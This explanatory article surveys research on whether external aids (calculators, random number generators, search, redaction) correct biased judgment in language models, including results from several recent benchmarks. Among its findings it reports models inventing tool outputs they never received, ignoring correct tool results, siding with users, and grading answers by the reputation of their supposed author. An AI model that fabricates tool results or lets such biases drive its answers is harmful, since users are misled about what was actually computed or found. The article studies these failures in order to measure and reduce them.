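# When Language Models Misjudge Their Tools: Limits on Correcting Bias with External Aids

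## External aids as a remedy for biased judgment

Large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, make some of the same systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgment. These errors matter because people use the models to estimate quantities, weigh evidence, make forecasts and recommend decisions. One remedy is to retrain the model or instruct it differently. Another is to leave the model unchanged and give it an external aid, which is anything outside the model that supplies a computation, fact or procedure meant to correct its judgment, such as a calculator, a random number generator, a search engine or a statistical model. Even a flawless aid can fail to help, because the model has to interpret the aid's output using the same judgment that the aid is meant to correct.

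A reasoning bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm for the right answer, such as the rules of probability or the outcome that later occurred. The departure is systematic if the errors lean the same way under the same conditions, so that averaging many answers does not remove them. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015), a handbook chapter on correcting such errors in people, describes a study of corporate finance chiefs. Over nine years, researchers asked them to forecast the yearly return of the American stock market as a range that they were 80% sure would contain the true figure. Only 33% of the ranges contained it.

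A disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 9% of the people who do not. Among 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of having the disease, or roughly 9%. An answer near 90% ignores how rare the disease is, a tempting error that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

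### Changing the decider or changing the environment

Attempts to correct such errors in people are called debiasing. Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, compared them with destructive testing in engineering, where breaking a design under load shows what was holding it up. Fischhoff sorted the remedies by whether the fault lay with the judge, the task or a mismatch between the two. Richard Larrick, in a 2004 review, called remedies that work from outside the individual "technological", as opposed to training people or paying them to be accurate. Soll and colleagues distinguish two approaches, modifying the person and modifying the environment. The first includes training, warnings and habits such as thinking of reasons why one might be wrong, and the second includes defaults and checklists. For example, when employers made enrolment in a retirement plan the default, enrolment rose by as much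 as 37 percentage points without employees needing to understand compound interest any better.

Formulas and decision aids don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are external to the person, and Larrick's technological category includes them, but Soll and colleagues discuss them under modifying the person, as things that a decider learns to use. That choice has some merit. An employer who enrols everyone by default has changed the environment outright, whereas a university that gives its admissions officers a formula has changed it only to the extent that they consult the formula and follow it. A language model with a calculator is in the same position as the admissions officers, since the calculator affects its answer only if the model uses it and accepts the result.

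Changing the decision environment seems to reduce bias more reliably than trying to change individuals, though the evidence is weaker than the raw counts suggest. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a systematic review of 38 studies, found that 14 of 18 interventions on the decision environment worked, against 7 of 18 aimed at individuals. Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach*, reviewed 100 tests of technological strategies and found 80 that their investigators reported as effective. But that review counted a strategy as effective if it produced one statistically significant difference between groups, however small. It included only published work, which tends to omit failures, and only 13 of the 80 articles behind the count drew their participants from the profession whose judgments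 were at issue. Two of the strategies made the bias significantly worse.

There is also reason to expect that changing the environment will work better than warning or training people. A warning helps people only if they notice when it applies, and they notice other people's biases far more readily than their own. Training has a similar weakness. Weather forecasters, who get constant feedback, judge the probability of weather events well, but experts of this kind are as overconfident as anyone else on other topics.

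Remedies that target the decision-maker itself also exist for language models. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) took the title question from research on human decisions and asked it after a model had answered. In one trial, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had assigned family words such as "home" to Sara and career words such as "salary" to John. When asked the question, it described its choices as following gender stereotypes. Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, but did not score whether the revised answers were better, and the method depends on someone asking the question. An external aid is meant to do more, by supplying a correct figure from a source that does not share the model's bias.

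### What people have done with good aids

People have long had access to such sources. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which formulas were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. Even a formula that gives every input the same weight tends to beat experts, because it applies one rule more consistently than they do. Yet people have often made such predictions without using formulas.

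In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined two terms that later work adopted: disuse, the neglect of automation that would help, and misuse, an overreliance on automation that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. They traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignored how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. If a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and the alarm wrongly sounds in 5% of normal checks, operators will hear about 50 false alarms for each real one and learn to ignore the sound. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failure. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, while the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in as a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.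 Operators can make either mistake without being stubborn or lazy. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), they may not recognise that they have a choice between the automatic and the manual method, or may misjudge how useful each would be.

Dietvorst and colleagues isolated one cause of disuse experimentally. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants to forecast the applicant's eventual class ranking. A statistical model built from the same kind of data made more accurate forecasts. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to watch the model make 15 forecasts, make 15 themselves, do both, or do neither, and showed the true result after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would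 set their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Five studies with 2,367 participants in total supported the explanation that people lose confidence faster in a formula than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

That finding is narrower than a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people become averse mainly after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later proposed letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts, and found that being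 able to make even slight adjustments made people more willing to use it. Adjustments can also make forecasts worse, however. In an older experiment that Soll and colleagues describe, people paid for accuracy were more inclined to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own ideas, and they did worse than people who had no such incentive.

Someone who consults an aid must still decide how far to move towards its answer. Psychologists study this by asking a person for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of the advice is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between the two original estimates. A person who first says 100, sees 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. If the adviser is about as accurate as the person, a weight near 0.5 is usually best, because averaging the two estimates partly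 cancels high and low errors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured these weights in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* and described the typical shortfall as egocentric discounting, meaning that people favour their own opinion over the adviser's. *Seeking advice* calls the underweighting of other people's estimates the most consistent finding in the field. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but can only guess at the adviser's.

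How much people discount advice varies with the setting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people forecast the course of municipal tasks with advice from two AI systems, and estimated that participants gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight. An equal split among three opinions would have given the same figure, so the experiment is not evidence that people strongly discount advice. It does show that getting advice is a separate problem from weighing it, because when participants had to take an extra step to get the AI system's advice, some never tried, and others tried and failed.

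Trusting an aid too much also causes errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse on the monitoring task than people who worked without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations when accurate instruments in plain view contradicted them (errors of commission). Missing information cannot explain the errors of commission, because the correct readings were available throughout. The researchers called this overreliance "automation bias".

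Advice can have this much influence without giving any reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people a piece of advice and then asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Among those who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing, 70% judged it right, compared with 27% of those who read its argument against. When the advice was only a recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. These figures measure influence rather than error, because the dilemma has no agreed answer. The same text moved people about as much under the name of a human-sounding "moral advisor", so the influence was not specific to machines.

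### How a tool call works

Language models receive most external aids as tools. A tool is an external aid that the model calls by writing a structured request. The result then appears in the model's context, the text it can draw on as it writes. The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. Suppose a developer wants to correct base-rate neglect and supplies a calculator for problems like the medical test. A call then runs as follows.

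1. The harness places a description of the tool in the context. It gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose and a list of the inputs it accepts. The calculator takes three numbers: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test is positive in healthy people.
2. A user asks about a positive result. The model begins either an answer or a request. This choice comes out of the same text prediction that produces every other word, so the phrasing of the question and of the tool description can sway it.
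3. If the model opts for the tool, it writes a request containing the tool's name and the inputs, here 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09.
4. The model stops writing. The harness reads the request, checks its form and runs the calculation. The check will catch a missing number, or a word where a number belongs. It will not catch a well-formed number that is wrong.
5. The harness adds the result, 0.092, to the context as text. If the calculation failed, it adds an error message.
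6. The model continues, with another request or with its final answer. The answer is ordinary text, and nothing in the mechanism obliges it to repeat the result or to agree with it.

Most commercial interfaces let the developer control the second step, the decision to call a tool. On the automatic setting, the model decides. A forced setting makes it call some tool, or one particular tool, before it can answer. The developer can also forbid calls, so that the model answers without a tool. This closed-book answer is the baseline for judging whether a tool helped. Even when a call is forced, the model still fills in the inputs and, once the result is back, writes its answer as freely as before.

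### The four judgments that remain with the model

On the automatic setting, the model has to judge whether to call the tool, what to ask it, what to report from the exchange, and how much to trust the result.

Whether a model should call a tool depends on whether it can answer the item well enough without it. A call is skipped when the model needed the tool but did not call it, and needless when the model could have answered alone. Skipped calls resemble human disuse, but the causes may differ. Participants in the admissions experiments avoided a formula after seeing it make mistakes, whereas a language model usually starts a conversation with no record of the tool's past performance unless the harness supplies one.

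The original bias can enter a tool through its inputs. A model that overlooks how rare the disease is might enter 0.5 as its prevalence. The calculator would then correctly compute 0.91 from the wrong input, and the biased conclusion would seem more credible because it had been calculated.

Reporting the aid's output was hardly an issue in the human experiments, where participants saw it on a screen and did not have to relay it to anyone. A language model has to relay its tool's output to the user, and it can produce an invented result, which is a value that the model presents as the tool's output, or as based on it, but that the tool never returned. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell such a value from a real one. The harness can log every request and result, and the log shows whether the tool returned the value.

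A model can trust a tool result too little or too much. An override is an answer that contradicts a tool result the model received, as when the tool returns 0.092 and the model still puts the chance of disease at 90%. Deference is adopting a tool result whether or not it is right. Deference is harmless when the tool is accurate and the inputs are sound, but it becomes the machine counterpart of automation bias when a faulty calculator returns 0.92 and the model repeats that figure.

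These judgments come one after another, so their failures accumulate. If a model that needs the tool gets each of the four judgments right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The final answer does not show which judgment failed. A model that puts the chance of disease at about 90% may never have called the calculator, may have given it the wrong base rate, may have made up its output, or may have read the correct output and ignored it. Each fault needs a different repair, and identifying it requires the log of tool calls as well as the answer.

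## Which biases an external aid can correct

An external aid corrects a bias only if it takes over the step where the error arises. A developer can find that step by writing out the correct procedure for the task and looking for the operation the model gets wrong. An aid can do nearly all of the work of making a random choice, but only part of the work of using a base rate.

### Random choice

Some tasks need a choice that nobody can predict, such as breaking a tie fairly or deciding which server to inspect for intruders. This involves listing the options, drawing one with the stated probabilities and reporting it. Language models are good at listing the options but bad at drawing one at random. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Flipping Against All Odds* with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model sets of 100 simulated coin flips and asked whether each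 set came from a coin with a stated bias. It was good at ruling out the wrong coins. When the model had to produce the flips itself, the same check matched them to the intended coin far less often, except for coins that always land the same way.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and Qwen models for one random digit in each of 1,024 separate calls. The counts were far from even, and 7 was often the most frequent. One Qwen model, asked for a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, always answered 42. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more varied, did not fix the problem. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make it worse. Before that training, a small OLMo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI gave no digit a probability above 14%, while its reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability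 of 69%. The language of the request can also matter. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1's coin tosses split 54 to 46 in Chinese but were highly skewed in French and Spanish.

This bias is harmful when someone can exploit it. Gu and colleagues had models guard four servers by choosing one to inspect. The attacker learns which server a model inspects least and attacks it. A guard that chooses evenly stops 25% of attacks. Three recent Gemini models, told to give each server an equal chance, would have stopped between 0.1% and 3.4%.

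The obvious aid is a random number generator. Most software uses a pseudo-random one, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Python's standard generator, for example, always returns 0.6394 first when seeded with 42.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The models correctly used Python's function for random integers, yet their answers remained strongly biased. Their code typically didn't set a seed, and the researchers suspect that the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code ran, started from the same seed on every call. Results improved when the prompt also told the models to seed the generator from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes omitted the necessary line and stayed biased to varying degrees.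 Even with time-based seeds, calls that ran at almost the same moment could favour certain numbers.

If the suspicion about the seed is right, the remaining bias came from how the aid was set up, not from the models' grasp of probability. A developer could easily miss this fault because the request and the code both look correct, and it shows up only in the counts from many separate runs. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which running Python did ease the sampling problem, so the outcome probably depends on the sandbox.

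Having the harness draw the random number and put it in the prompt is safer. One model received the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven to get 4.48, dropped the fraction and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour, purple. Given such numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters produced digits that passed a statistical test for an even spread. They needed at least 8 billion to produce numbers that followed a bell curve. These models can evidently use randomness that they cannot generate. Models that had to invent their own seeds were also biased, favouring particular ones.

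Xiao and colleagues reduced the bias by adapting rejection sampling, without giving the model a tool to call. This standard statistical method proposes candidates from an easy distribution and discards some so that the rest match a harder one. For example, the target could be a coin that lands on 1 in 30% of flips.

1. A program flips a fair coin and puts the outcome in the prompt, along with descriptions of both coins.
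2. The model decides whether to accept the outcome. It should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.
3. The program keeps the accepted outcomes. Out of 100 flips, that leaves about 50 zeros and 21 ones, which is the required 30%.

Llama's average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6 across 101 target coins and four prompt wordings. Even a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points with 100 flips per coin. Changing the wording alone helped less, and asking for longer reasoning had no consistent effect across models. The method still relies on outside randomness. When the target is a fair coin, the model should accept every candidate, so all the randomness comes from the program that proposes them.

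A source of randomness may also fail to help if the model favours one of the outcomes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break ties between two leisure activities by choosing at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the activities that they had rated more highly in a separate conversation. They remained biased even with a tool that returned the Unix time, a running count of seconds that they could have used to choose randomly. The clock makes a choice random only if the model checks it and has decided beforehand which readings stand for which activity. If a harness assigned the readings to activities and made the draw, the model would only have to report the outcome.

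### Base-rate neglect

Consider a variant of the earlier medical test, for a disease that again affects 1% of people. This test detects 80% of cases but also comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy people. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that someone who tests positive is ill:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.0080 / 0.1030 ≈ 7.8%

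A model can neglect the base rate by using the wrong formula as well as by entering the wrong inputs. For example, it might use a calculator to compute 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), get 0.893, and report a chance of 89%. The division is correct, but the formula is wrong because omitting the base rate is equivalent to entering a prevalence of 0.5.

A more specialised tool can take over more of the procedure. If the tool applies Bayes' rule and requires a prevalence as input, the model can no longer leave out the base rate, though it can still enter a wrong one. The model can simply copy the prevalence if the problem states it, but otherwise it has to find a figure for the right population, which the tool cannot do.

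The newest models may not need this help on textbook problems. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six model configurations without tools, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the problem set out the figures clearly, all six came so close to the Bayesian answer that little error was left to correct. Models that answered without an extended reasoning phase had more trouble with problems told as stories. Their average error on a single estimate ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B to 26 for Qwen3 8B, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was off by less than 0.1 points.

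In another experiment by Jhang, asking four models to write out the arithmetic cut their average error from 5.05 points to 0.76. Much of the error therefore seems to have come from combining the figures without intermediate steps, which a calculator might also have fixed. But the wording of the request matters. Another template, which asked for a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate, reduced one non-reasoning model's error on the story problems but increased the error of three others.

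### Why instructions are an uncertain alternative

A developer might tell the model to avoid a bias, which takes less work than adding a tool. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For biases of judgment, such as anchoring and being swayed by money already spent, it posed each problem with and without a cue meant to sway the answer, and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the cue. A prompt to think carefully and consider only objective facts lowered this accuracy by 4.4 points on average.

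The average hides large differences between biases. Accuracy on framing effects, where equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. On hyperbolic discounting, or overvaluing immediate rewards, it fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. On the disposition effect, or selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long, it fell from 82.4% to 62.8%. The measure is imperfect because some of the cues are relevant evidence. In one problem, the model must estimate how likely a new product is to succeed, and the cue is that a competitor's similar product did well. A model that raises its estimate after reading this is not obviously biased.

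Huang and colleagues had much better results with the tendency to choose the first answer on a list, improving their measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. However, the debiased version in that test both shuffled the options and told the model that their order was random, so the improvement can't be attributed to the instruction alone. Shuffling is itself an external aid, and it requires no judgment from the model.

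### Tests of aids against social bias and in judging

Few experiments have let a model call a tool to counter a specific bias. Besides the work on random choice, the clearest example is *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor studied racial bias, gender bias and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. To test for racial and gender bias, they had GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without being told the person's race and gender.

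Adding those details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn even odds into about 47 to 1. The researchers then asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without the details. This reduced the systematic bias towards some groups but moved the answers further from those the model gave when it had not seen the details, to an average distance of 9.24.

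Christian and Mazor gave models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees only what the first copy passes on. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these requests, but a third of them contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. When the researchers instead supplied answers to correctly redacted prompts, the models mostly adopted them, and their decisions came much closer to those they made without seeing race or gender. The tool can remove the influence of a detail that the fresh copy never sees, but the first copy has to use the tool and leave out every clue to that detail.

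There is even less evidence on the classic biases of judgment. For base-rate neglect and anchoring, it is hard to find a controlled experiment that compares the same model's answers with and without a tool.

More aids exist for judges, which are models that grade or compare other models' answers. Most run in the harness, so the judge does not have to call them. Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this position bias at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. One of its remedies is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

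Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and calling a tie when the verdicts differ, removes the advantage of position but does not help the judge tell good answers from bad. When Huang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of answers in both orders, the choice depended on position in 30% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. Under the tie rule, Qwen would have had no verdict on about two thirds of the pairs. Swapping the order also does not correct a preference for long answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

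Another approach corrects the judge's verdicts afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a statistical model that adjusts a judge's stated confidence to match how often it is right. The adjustment is meant to hold overall and within particular groups of answers, including those from models in the judge's own family. On several sets of paired answers, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy within groups, including groups that nobody had specified in advance, and improved the judge's predictions. It does not change how the judge reads an answer, and it needs relevant data to learn the correction.

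A judge with general-purpose tools can still be biased. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents, models that can run programs and edit files, to grade answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex. Deleting the column of names before the agent opened the file would have removed the cue.

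### Sorting biases by where the error arises

The table applies the matching procedure to these cases, and to errors of factual recall.

| Problem | What an aid can take over | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven random choice | Drawing the number | Matching numbers to options and reporting the result |
| Arithmetic slips | The calculation | Choosing the formula and its inputs |
| Base-rate neglect | Applying Bayes' rule | Noticing that a base rate matters and finding the right one |
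| Faulty recall of facts | Looking up the fact | Wording the search and assessing the source |
| Influence of race, gender or model names | Removing the details before the model sees them | Deciding which details are irrelevant and finding indirect clues |
| Position bias in a judge | Running both orders | Judging the quality of the answers |

External aids generally correct biases of execution better than biases of framing. In an execution error, the model sets up the problem correctly but does the arithmetic, sampling or recall badly. In a framing error, it sets up the wrong problem, for example by omitting the base rate, starting from an irrelevant number (anchoring) or looking only for support for its first guess (confirmation bias). This rule is an inference from a few experiments, and one bias can involve both kinds of error. A developer can tell them apart by giving the model the correct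 formula and inputs. If the answer is still wrong, the error is in execution and a calculator should help. If the answer is now right, the error was in framing, and a calculator that only evaluates the model's own formula will probably repeat it.

An aid can still help with a framing error if someone other than the model decides how the problem is framed. For example, a developer can require a field for prevalence, redact an application, or run a comparison in both orders. Each of these measures works only against a bias that the developer has anticipated.

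## Testing whether a model calls the aid when it should

Even a suitable aid can't correct a bias unless the model calls it. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model calls it at the right times. A model that solves 80 of 100 medical-test problems with a calculator available might have solved the same 80 without it. It might also have called the calculator on 50 problems it could do alone and skipped it on the 20 it got wrong. To distinguish these cases, evaluators need a record of the calls and the model's results on each problem with and without the calculator.

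### Three runs of every item

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test around that comparison. The test gives the model each item three times.

1. In the first run the model has no tool. This gives the closed-book answer and its score.
2. In the second run the harness forces a call. The score depends on how well the model uses the tool as well as on how good the tool is.
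3. In the third run the model is free to choose, and the tester records whether it called.

All scores run from 0 to 1. Let A(x) be the closed-book score on item x and B(x) the score with a forced call. The model needs the tool on x if A(x) falls below a threshold for an acceptable answer. The utility of the tool on x is

U(x) = B(x) − A(x)

Comparing need with the model's choices in the third run shows which calls it skipped and which were needless.

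No score can exceed 1, so U(x) can be at most 1 − A(x). If the model already solves an item perfectly, calling the aid can't raise the score and may lower it. The same limit holds for averages, so even a perfect Bayes calculator could have added almost nothing on Jhang's clearly stated base-rate problems.

Need does not guarantee utility, however. The tool may return nothing relevant, or the model may use it badly. Four invented items show how the two quantities come apart, with the threshold at 0.9:

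| Item | Score without the tool | Score with a forced call | Does the model need the tool? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes | +0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No | −0.4 |

The average score is 0.675 with no calls and 0.75 with a call on every item. A model that called on items 1 and 2 would score 0.85, while one that called on items 3 and 4 would score 0.575. Both call half the time, so the call rate alone is a poor measure of how well a model decides when to call.

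Wu and colleagues compare each model with a hindsight-optimal policy, which calls the aid exactly when U(x) is positive. Its score is the average of the higher of A(x) and B(x) on each item, which is 0.85 in the example. This score is an upper bound, and no real model could follow the policy because it requires knowing both results before deciding whether to call.

The bound can also be too high, because it counts lucky answers as gains from better decisions. Suppose that a tool has no effect, and that a model gets each item right 80% of the time with or without it. At least one of two independent runs will be right 96% of the time. The hindsight-optimal policy would therefore score 0.96, suggesting that better decisions could gain 16 points when they could gain nothing. Averaging several runs of each item with the tool and several without it, before comparing the two, reduces this error.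 Wu and colleagues ran their open models at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation in the answers, but had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at temperature 1 because its interface did not offer 0.

### Seven models with a search engine and a calculator

The experiment covered GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model had either a calculator or a web search that returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and an address.

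The models did three tasks with each tool. With the search engine, they described 500 people, places and things whose names came from real ChatGPT conversations, answered 500 questions adapted from real users' requests, and answered 314 short factual questions from an existing benchmark. With the calculator, they solved 1,319 word problems containing large numbers, multiplied chains of two to seven numbers, and squared numbers of up to 40 digits.

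In the description task, GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against the web. The score is the share of claims it judged correct. The percentages in the table are the shares of items on which the model, or the hindsight-optimal policy, searched.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Free to choose | Hindsight-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
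| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose fairly well when to search but searched too rarely. Its own choices raised its score by 0.11, while searching on a random 30% of items would have raised it by about 0.045, or 30% of the gain from searching every time. The best policy in hindsight searched about twice as often as the model did and reached a score of 0.81.

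Mistral never searched, so it stayed at 0.70, although it reached 0.83 when forced to search. Llama searched every time, so its free run was no different from its forced run. GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the hindsight-optimal policy but gained nothing, so it must often have searched on the wrong items. It is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.85 and the 0.94 bound a better decision rule could close, because GPT-5.5 is the model for which luck is most likely to inflate the bound.

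No model did better on this task when free to choose than when it had to search. Forced searches still lowered some scores, though the averages don't show this. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers into low (scores up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above) bands, and counted an item as needing search if its closed-book answer was in the low or middle band. Of the 350 items that needed search, 154 (44%) moved up a band with a forced search, 188 stayed in the same band and 8 fell. Of the 150 already in the high band, 48 (32%) fell. These counts leave out smaller changes within a band, which is why the hindsight-optimal policy searched on 61% of all items although only 31% moved up a band.

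One item that got worse with search was "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim that the judge extracted was correct. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the two clubs instead and scored 0.58. Searching would have been reasonable if the user meant football, but it replaced a good answer to the more obvious reading of the question.

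Wu and colleagues repeated the description task with other search engines and got consistent results. With Perplexity's search engine, searching improved 173 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers. When free to choose, the model searched on 79 of those 173 items and lost accuracy by not searching on the other 94. It also searched on 65 of the 327 items where searching brought no improvement. Those searches were not necessarily needless, because on some of those items the model may have needed help that the search engine did not provide.

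The calculator tasks show the difference between need and utility more clearly. When squaring large numbers, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.11 unaided and 1.00 when forced to call the calculator. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00 both ways, although it called the calculator every time it had the choice. It needed help on nearly every item, but a free, exact and relevant tool did not improve its score.

On the word problems, forced calculator calls lowered six of the seven models' scores. Mistral's fell from 0.52 to 0.28, and only GPT-5.5's rose, from 0.72 to 0.75. These problems require the model to work out from a story what to calculate, which the calculator cannot do. On the short factual questions, forced search raised the scores of all six open models by at least 0.25, but the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell from 0.65 without search to 0.57.

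Across seven models and six tasks, letting the model choose when to call the aid beat both blanket rules, always calling it and never calling it, in only three of 42 combinations. The largest margin was 0.04, for GPT-OSS-120B on the questions from real users, where it scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search and 0.57 when free to choose. But a developer has to run both blanket rules to find the better one, because it differs between tasks and sometimes between models on the same task.

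The same scores can measure how well a model allocates a limited number of calls. A model limited to K calls should use them on the K items with the highest positive utility. Wu and colleagues gave the models a price per call and a total budget. Most models called less as the price rose, but they regularly exceeded the budget, even when the prompt stated how many calls remained. When they had to work out that number themselves, all of them failed to control their use. Choosing calls with hidden-state probes, small classifiers trained to estimate need from a model's internal activations, generally made better use of the same budget.

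The scores for open-ended answers call for some caution because they depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers and endorsed between 92.1% and 99.9% of them. Because the reviewers approved nearly everything, these rates are little evidence of whether they would have caught an error. The third reviewer's rare objections also matched those of the other two hardly more often than chance. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the review as a limited check. They also capped answers at 512 tokens (word fragments), so the results may understate how much search could improve longer answers.

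The wording of the questions may also affect how often a model searches. The description task asked models, "could you tell me what you know about" each name, which can be read as a request to answer from memory. Mistral searched on none of these items, but it searched on 44% of the real users' questions and about 80% of the short factual ones. A developer who tests a model with one style of question could therefore badly misjudge how often it will search in actual use.

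### Finding the step that failed

A low score with a forced call does not show why the tool failed to help. To address this, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels each response with the step at which it went wrong. Its 1,000 tasks are split evenly among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls, which ask for common knowledge that the model should supply without a tool. The model has nine tools available for every task.

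The tools are mock functions that return planted values, which Soni chose to contradict what a model is likely to remember. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the model's training data suggest about $180. If the model answers $247.83, it has almost certainly used the tool's result, whereas an answer of $180 suggests that it relied on memory. The benchmark shows only that a wrong value differs from the tool's, not where it came from.

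Each task has two stages. The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it calls, the harness adds the planted result to the context, and the model then writes its answer with further calls switched off. Every response gets one label. Besides a correct response, and a wrong answer given without a tool on a control, there are four:

| Soni's label | Where it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
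| Tool-Skip | Tasks that require a tool | The harness ran no valid call, including when the model refused to answer or wrote a request as ordinary text |
| Result-Ignore | Tasks that require a tool | The model called, but its answer does not reflect the returned value |
| Output-Fabrication | Tasks that require a tool | The model called, but its answer adds invented details, such as a date or statistic that the tool never returned |
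| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Controls | The model called a tool |

Result-Ignore is broader than an override because it also covers empty or vague answers that don't contradict anything. Tool-Skip is also broader than its name suggests. Both models that helped assign the labels had instructions to choose it whenever the expected tool was missing from the log, so calling the wrong one of the nine tools could count as a skip.

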